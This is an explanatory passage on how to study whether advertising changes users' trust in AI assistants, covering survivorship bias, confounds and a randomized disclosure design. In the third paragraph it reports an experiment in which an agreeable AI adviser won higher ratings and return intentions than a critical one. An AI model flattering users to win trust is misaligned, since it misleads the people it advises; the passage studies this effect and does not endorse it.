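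Surveying people before and after an event such as the start of advertising would help show how it affects trust, but people who distrust the assistant may stop using it. Suppose 60 of 100 users think their assistant serves them and 40 don't. Ads then appear, and 30 of the doubters leave. Among the remaining 70 users, 86 percent think the assistant serves them, up from 60 percent of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by surveying the same people both times, including those who leave.

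Even then, other things change at the same time. A company may release a better model in the month that it introduces ads, and people may use the assistant more while trusting its motives less. Use may also fall because people find ads annoying, not because they suspect the answers. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" the assistant would not separate their views of its accuracy from their views of its aims.

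Experiments can also fail to separate these causes. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an agreeable or a critical adviser, so they can be confident that the difference in replies caused the difference in ratings. But agreement raised the perceived quality of the replies, both kinds of trust and the stated likelihood of returning. Participants may have wanted to return because they thought the adviser meant well, found its answers useful, or enjoyed being told they were right.

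A company that runs ads could separate some of these causes. It could give randomly chosen users the same answers from the same model and tell only half of them about a real sponsor. If the users who were told then let the assistant do less than the others did, neither the quality of its answers nor habit could explain the difference. The company would still have to ask both groups whose interests they thought the assistant served, because some people might object to advertising without thinking it had affected the advice.
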